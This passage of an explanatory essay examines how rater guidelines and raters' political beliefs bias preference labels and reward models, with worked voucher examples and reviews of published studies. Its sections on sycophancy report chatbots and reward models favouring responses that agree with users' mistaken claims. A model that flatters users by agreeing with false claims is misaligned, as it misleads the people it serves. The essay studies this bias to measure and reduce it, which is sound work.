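A developer could reduce these disagreements by listing the questions that raters should treat as open and supplying sources for disputed facts, so that raters on both sides start from the same assumptions. But the developer's judgement about which questions are open would then replace the raters', and any bias in it would slant every label in the same direction.

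### Telling raters how to treat a topic

The OpenAssistant rule about giving two viewpoints is already a decision of this kind, though it treats both sides alike, at least on paper. A reported instruction at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is less even-handed. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* cites a Business Insider report that xAI instructs internal reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. This remains an allegation because it comes from press reporting, not from a guideline that xAI released.

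Built In also quotes Musk as saying the company wants "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". A company might defend the alleged instruction on those grounds. If a chatbot has learned to make unsupported progressive claims, asking reviewers to look for them could make its answers more accurate.

But the instruction would create a bias if reviewers had to challenge only progressive answers. Even a reviewer with no opinion about socialism would then carry out the one-sided search for faults that Edwards and Smith described.

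A company could correct a slant without adding another by having reviewers apply the same checks to answers on both sides. If the progressive answers contain more unsupported claims, they will still score lower.

### Four types of wording

The instructions in these guidelines fall into four types:

- A bare disclaimer tells raters to ignore their own opinion, like OpenAssistant's line about personal beliefs. In experiments, appeals to fairness have left large belief effects.
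- A substituted viewpoint gives raters someone else to judge for, such as the people in Google's rating locale or the friend in IBM's question. Nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces the belief effect.
- Defined criteria tell raters what to look for, as NVIDIA's guidelines do. Detailed criteria can greatly increase agreement, and teaching critical questions may slightly improve discrimination, but neither result shows that raters become more neutral.
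- A prescribed treatment tells raters how a response should handle the topic, for example by giving at least two viewpoints.

Real guidelines combine these approaches. Google's include a disclaimer, a substituted viewpoint and many pages of criteria. OpenAssistant's include a disclaimer, criteria and a prescribed treatment. NVIDIA's rely mostly on criteria, but the preference for responses that address uncertainty is a mild form of prescribed treatment.

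To see how much the wording matters, suppose a user asks whether the government should give parents vouchers for private schools. Response A argues for vouchers with three relevant reasons, each backed by an accurate figure, and answers the main objection. Response B gives two reasons on each side without any figures and reaches no conclusion. The table shows which response raters would choose if they followed each instruction perfectly.

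| Wording | What raters ask themselves | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Bare disclaimer | Which is better, leaving my opinion aside? | Unclear |
| Substituted viewpoint | Which would most people here prefer? | Probably A if most people support vouchers, B if most oppose them |
| Defined criteria | Which gives better support for its claims? | A |
| Prescribed treatment | Which gives at least two viewpoints? | B |

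The disclaimer alone doesn't determine which response a rater should choose, because it doesn't define a good response. One rater may prefer A for its evidence and another may prefer B for its balance, even if neither cares about vouchers.

When raters judge from a substituted viewpoint, the same two responses can receive opposite labels in two countries. That may suit a search engine that serves each country separately, but such labels are a poor measure of argument quality, because a response's evidence is no weaker in one country than in another.

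The criterion in the table is narrower than NVIDIA's guidelines, under which annotators could also prefer B. If they decide that the voucher question has no definite answer, they should generally prefer the response that addresses this, and B comes closer to doing so than A. Two sets of guidelines can therefore lead to different labels even when both define their criteria.

The wording of the instructions matters much less when the user specifies the stance. If the user asks for a speech in favour of vouchers, B doesn't fulfil the request, so raters should choose A under any of the four instructions. Even OpenAssistant's rule about two viewpoints doesn't apply, because the user hasn't asked for the assistant's own opinion.

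### Following the rules or arguing well

A developer that publishes rules for how its chatbot should answer may want raters to apply them. OpenAssistant's contributors had to judge quality by how well a reply followed the project's guidelines, which included the rules for writing replies. A contributor who preferred B because it gave two viewpoints would be following those guidelines, but the label would record that B followed a rule about balance, regardless of A's evidence.

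To check what such a label measures, a developer could remove A's figures, replace two of its reasons with irrelevant ones, and see whether the label changes. Raters who judge how well each response supports its claims might switch from A to B. Raters who only ask whether a response gives two viewpoints will choose B in both cases, so their labels will be the same for the strong and weak versions of A.

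Supporters and opponents of vouchers would also agree on B, so the belief effect would disappear even though the raters hadn't judged the arguments at all.

A developer may have good reasons to want a chatbot that doesn't take sides on vouchers, even when it could argue one side well. But it would be better to ask raters separately whether the response handles the topic in the required way and how well it supports its claims. The developer could then see that A has better evidence and still train the chatbot to answer more like B.

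Once both responses follow the rule, raters have to compare their quality again, and their opinions can affect the result. Two responses may each give two reasons for vouchers and two against, but one may make a stronger case in favour. Supporters of vouchers may consider that response fairer. Stray and colleagues found that people rated a one-sided response from their own side about as fair as a balanced one. Some raters may therefore think that A meets a requirement to be balanced, unless the guideline tells them to count the viewpoints.

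### Did the raters comply?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a partial check of whether NVIDIA's annotators followed their guidelines. Researchers used a language model to search the annotators' explanations of their choices for 24 factors from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, such as politeness, empathy and persuasiveness. Factors close to NVIDIA's own criteria appeared in 90.1% of the explanations, style factors in 5.9%, and similarity to the user's prompt in 1.4%. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked.

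The check can't show whether annotators' own opinions affected their choices. An annotator who opposes vouchers might give a pro-voucher response a low rating and explain that it is inaccurate or incomplete, which fits the criteria. As in the experiment on the law of large numbers, the explanations can look unbiased when the ratings aren't. The check also didn't compare these annotators with any who hadn't received the guidance.

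For the 2025 dataset, annotators also had to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that..." in their explanations. This makes the explanations more uniform but makes it harder to notice when an annotator is giving an opinion.

Agreement between annotators doesn't settle the matter either. Wang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.89 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, but they attribute it partly to removing annotations that didn't fit the rest. Three to five people compared each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and discarded the pair if those three differed by more than 2 points.

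This procedure can make a political split look like agreement. Suppose five annotators compare two equally good responses, one for vouchers and one against. The three who support vouchers give −2 and the two who oppose them give 2. The researchers would keep the three identical ratings, discard the other two, and record a clear preference for the response in favour. Whenever five annotators split into two camps and each camp gives a single rating, at least three ratings will match, so the researchers always keep the pair and the larger camp decides the label.

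With three annotators, two ratings of −2 and one of 2 would differ by 4 points, and the researchers would discard the pair. A disputed comparison can therefore disappear from the dataset or look uncontroversial, depending on how many people rated it. The procedure makes sense for removing careless annotators, since someone who clicks at random will often disagree with everyone else, but it can also remove people who hold a minority opinion.

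OpenAssistant combined its contributors' rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, which gives priority to the preferences that most voters share. If two contributors prefer A to B and a third prefers B, A ranks above B. The project chose this method to represent contributors' preferences as faithfully as possible. It reduces the influence of individual quirks but doesn't protect against an opinion that most contributors share.

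Nobody appears to have published a randomised test of any of these guidelines. Google has enough raters to test its sentence about personal opinions by leaving it out of the manual for a randomly chosen half of the raters in a locale.

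## How a remaining belief effect enters a reward model

If raters' beliefs still affect their preference labels despite a stance-neutral instruction, a reward model trained on those labels can learn the effect. How much it learns depends on how biased the raters are and how evenly their opinions are divided.

### From labels to rewards

Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

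chance that A wins = logistic(reward of A − reward of B), where logistic(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

A has a 50% chance of winning if the rewards are equal and a 73.1% chance if its reward is higher by 1. Conversely, if A wins a share w of comparisons, the reward difference that best fits the labels is the log-odds of winning, ln[w ÷ (1 − w)].

Suppose A argues for school vouchers, B argues against them, and the two are equally good. A rater with no opinion would choose each half the time. For everyone else, agreement adds d to the log-odds of choosing the response on their own side. If a share p of the raters agrees with A, then:

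A's share of wins = p × logistic(d) + (1 − p) × logistic(−d)

When p is 0.7 and d is 1, supporters of vouchers choose A 73.1% of the time and opponents choose it 26.9% of the time. A therefore wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 26.9% = 59.2% of comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.37. The responses are equally good, so A's extra 0.37 of reward comes from the raters' beliefs.

| Raters who agree with A | d | A wins | Unearned reward |
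|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 70% | 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.5 | 54.9% | 0.20 |
| 50% | any value | 50% | 0 |

An instruction that halves d removes nearly half of the unearned reward. Collecting more labels from the same pool removes none of it and only makes the 59.2% estimate more precise. With p at 0.7 and d at 1, B would have to be good enough for a neutral rater to choose it about 61% of the time to receive the same reward as A.

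These values of d are invented. The experiments on political arguments measured belief effects in points on a rating scale, which don't convert directly into log-odds.

Training can make a small lead much larger. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show that, in the ideal case, a penalty of strength λ means an extra lead of Δ multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(Δ ÷ λ). Suppose λ is 0.2 and the chatbot was equally likely to give either response before training. A lead of 0.20 then makes it choose A over B about 73% of the time. A lead of 0.37, which corresponds to a pool that preferred A in 59% of comparisons, makes it choose A, the response that argues for vouchers, about 87% of the time.

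### What a balanced pool doesn't fix

A pool with equal numbers of supporters and opponents gives neither side an unearned lead, however biased the raters are, but it makes differences in quality look smaller. Suppose A is better by 1, and neutral raters would choose it 73.1% of the time. If d is 1, supporters choose A 88.1% of the time and opponents 50%, for an average of 69.0%. The reward model then learns a lead of 0.80 instead of 1. If d is 2, it learns only 0.45. The labels are also noisier. With d at 1, a developer would need about one and a half times as many comparisons as with neutral raters to be equally sure that A is better.

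A pool can also be balanced on one question and lopsided on another. In a pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 70% might support vouchers and 30% might support a wealth tax. With d at 1, a response supporting vouchers gains 0.37 and an equally good response supporting the tax loses 0.37. Averaging the two topics would make the pool look neutral.

Balancing raters across political sides doesn't help when most raters on both sides believe the same false premise. Suppose 80% of raters wrongly think that vouchers always cover a private school's full fees. If this belief adds 1 to their log-odds of choosing a response that repeats the mistake over an otherwise equal one that corrects it, and the other raters' log-odds fall by 1, the mistaken response wins 63.9% of comparisons and its reward is 0.57 higher. Raters on both sides therefore need sources for the disputed fact.

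### Three explanations for a slanted reward model

A reward model may give the pro-voucher response a higher score because it has learned to reward agreement with the user, because its raters supported vouchers, or because of something unrelated to the raters, such as the text that its developers first trained it on. These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | A supporter of vouchers asks | An opponent asks | After retraining with raters who oppose vouchers |
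|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | Pro-voucher response scores higher | Anti-voucher response scores higher | No change |
| Agreement with the raters | Pro-voucher response scores higher | Pro-voucher response scores higher | Anti-voucher response scores higher |
| Lean from another source | Pro-voucher response scores higher | Pro-voucher response scores higher | No change |

Only the second is the belief effect that a stance-neutral instruction is meant to reduce. Most published evidence is about the other two.

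### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of sycophancy's origins in preference data, from Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the company's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then used the features to predict which response the crowd workers had preferred, and were right for 71.3% of new pairs. This was about as accurate as a large preference model (another name for a reward model) trained on the same data.

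Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, although raters also favoured truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6%. If that means a rise from 50% to 56%, a single feature is worth at most 0.24 of reward.

Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model for Claude 2 gave a higher score to a persuasive response that agreed with the user than to a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used a similar preference model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts.

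Crowd workers who hadn't written the prompts and couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They may have believed some of the misconceptions already or found the agreeing response convincing. Sharma and colleagues report only the workers' choices, which aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* measured the same tilt in public reward models. For each factual question where the user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. With more answers to choose from, the kept answer agreed with the user's mistake more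 often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

The newest measurement suggests that agreement in preference data is often warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with a claim by the user, and whether the claim was valid. In a separate check, the model matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 examples. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response agreed with the claim more than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less.

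| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 58.8% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, close to the 59.2% in the voucher example. But the 58.8% isn't an estimate of unearned reward, because raters should prefer a response that agrees with a valid claim. The row for invalid claims is more worrying, at least for Chatbot Arena. Some of the groups may be small, though, and with 100 comparisons, the minimum for inclusion, a gap could be off by about 15 points.

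Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using chatbots, Anthropic asked its crowd workers to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these procedures put people in different roles, which may partly explain the results. The datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so the comparison can't show how much the procedure matters.

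Even without human raters, a model can learn to agree with users. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score responses during training. The scoring criteria either emphasised or suppressed values, such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when trained with criteria that emphasised these values. A company that replaces its raters with an AI judge therefore still has to word the judge's instructions carefully.

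### Agreement with the rater

When the person who writes a prompt also chooses between the responses, agreeing with the user is almost the same as agreeing with the rater. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that this produces more sycophantic reward models than independent rating does, because raters who share the user's mistake will reward it. The high figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, but a proper test would take one set of response pairs and randomly assign each pair to the prompt's author or to someone else.

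Independent rating would make the rater's opinion match the user's less often, but it wouldn't remove the belief effect. An independent rater who supports vouchers may still prefer the pro-voucher response, even when the user opposes vouchers.

*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) comes closer to showing that raters' politics can affect a trained model. The researchers had Republicans, Democrats and Independents label reactions to LGBTQ+ news as "hope speech" or not, and trained a separate model on each group's labels. The models agreed with one another more than raters from different groups did, so training reduced the political differences. But the Democrat and Independent models still agreed more with each other than with the Republican one. These models classified text rather than scoring chatbot responses, so the study doesn't give a value for d in a reward model.

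### Lean from other sources

A political lean in a reward model doesn't by itself show that its raters were biased. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three open reward models trained on human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

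The researchers then trained reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four datasets and three sizes of language model. They removed the political examples they found, at most about 2% of any dataset. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. No rater had chosen between political responses in this training, so a belief effect in preference labels can't explain the result.

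The lean also varied by topic. In the three existing models, right-leaning statements scored about 0.13 higher on taxation but 1.37 lower on climate change. On the death penalty, left-leaning statements scored higher in the existing models, while right-leaning statements scored higher in the truth-trained models. Some of these gaps may reflect accuracy, since the two statements paired on a topic weren't necessarily equally true. Fulay and colleagues found little evidence that differences in style could explain the lean, except in the dataset of AI-generated facts. They left the source of the lean open.

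One possible source of a remaining belief effect is the language model that developers start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They then had the models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom", and the Gemma version favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two versions close together, and that still didn't close the gap with a third model, Qwen.

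Both versions learned from the same labels, so raters' opinions can't account for the difference between them. Christian and colleagues attribute bias in reward models to pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. This could plausibly explain the lean that Fulay and colleagues found, although a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't a position on taxes or climate policy.

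The direction of a lean also depends on the measure. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, converted the scores of seven reward models into probabilities of choosing each answer to 493 survey questions, and compared these with how different groups of Americans answered. The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, which is not what one would expect from a simple left-wing lean. The order of political parties, from best to worst match, was similar across the models (an average rank correlation of 0.83). But if a model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its probabilities will be nearly equal, and it will look closest to whichever group is most divided.

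*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six chatbots all leaned left on three political questionnaires, but argues that such tests partly measure the chatbots' agreement with whoever seems to be asking. A developer should therefore test a reward model with users on both sides of an issue and with users who give no opinion.

To isolate the effect of the raters' beliefs, a developer could have supporters and opponents of vouchers label the same pairs, then train two reward models from the same starting model, one on each group's labels. If both models lean the same way, the lean probably comes from something other than the raters' beliefs about vouchers.

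### What a dataset has to record

Few developers could run that comparison on data they already have. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference datasets available to researchers typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with a timestamp, but don't reliably identify the rater. Their paper proposes a way to audit whether stressful working conditions change raters' choices. It offers a hypothesis and no evidence that this has happened, but an audit of the belief effect would need many of the same records:

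- a code for each rater, so that researchers can link one person's choices without knowing their name
- the rater's view on the issue, recorded before they see any responses
- the stance of the user and of each response
- the version of the guideline that the rater received
- the time of each choice and the rater's team or contractor
- every label, including those that the developer later discards

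With these records, a developer can separate quality from belief. In the earlier example, where response A was better, supporters chose it 88.1% of the time and opponents 50%, which are log-odds of 2 and 0. Half the difference between these log-odds is d, which equals 1. Their average is A's true lead, which is also 1, whereas pooling the labels gave only 0.80. This method works if agreement affects both camps equally. Since most pairs receive only a few labels, the developer would have to estimate d across many pairs on the same topic.

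A developer who assigns guideline versions at random can use them to check whether a new instruction reduced d. With about 7,500 independent comparisons of equally good responses, split evenly between the two camps and two guidelines, the developer could measure a fall in d from 1 to 0.5 to within about 0.1.

Real labels aren't fully independent, because raters on the same team share training and working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Assigning both guidelines within every team would help, because whatever a team has in common would then affect the labels under both guidelines.

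Discarded labels matter because removing raters can change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators in two datasets reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who filters raters for consistency should therefore check whether the filter removes more people from one camp, and this check requires the original labels.

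Developers usually test a reward model by checking how well it predicts labels kept out of training, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this can't expose a bias if those labels come from the same pool of raters. In the pool where 70% support vouchers and d is 1, a reward model that always favours the pro-voucher response predicts 59.2% of the choices between equally good responses. One that correctly treats them as equal can do no better than 50%, so the biased model would look more accurate.
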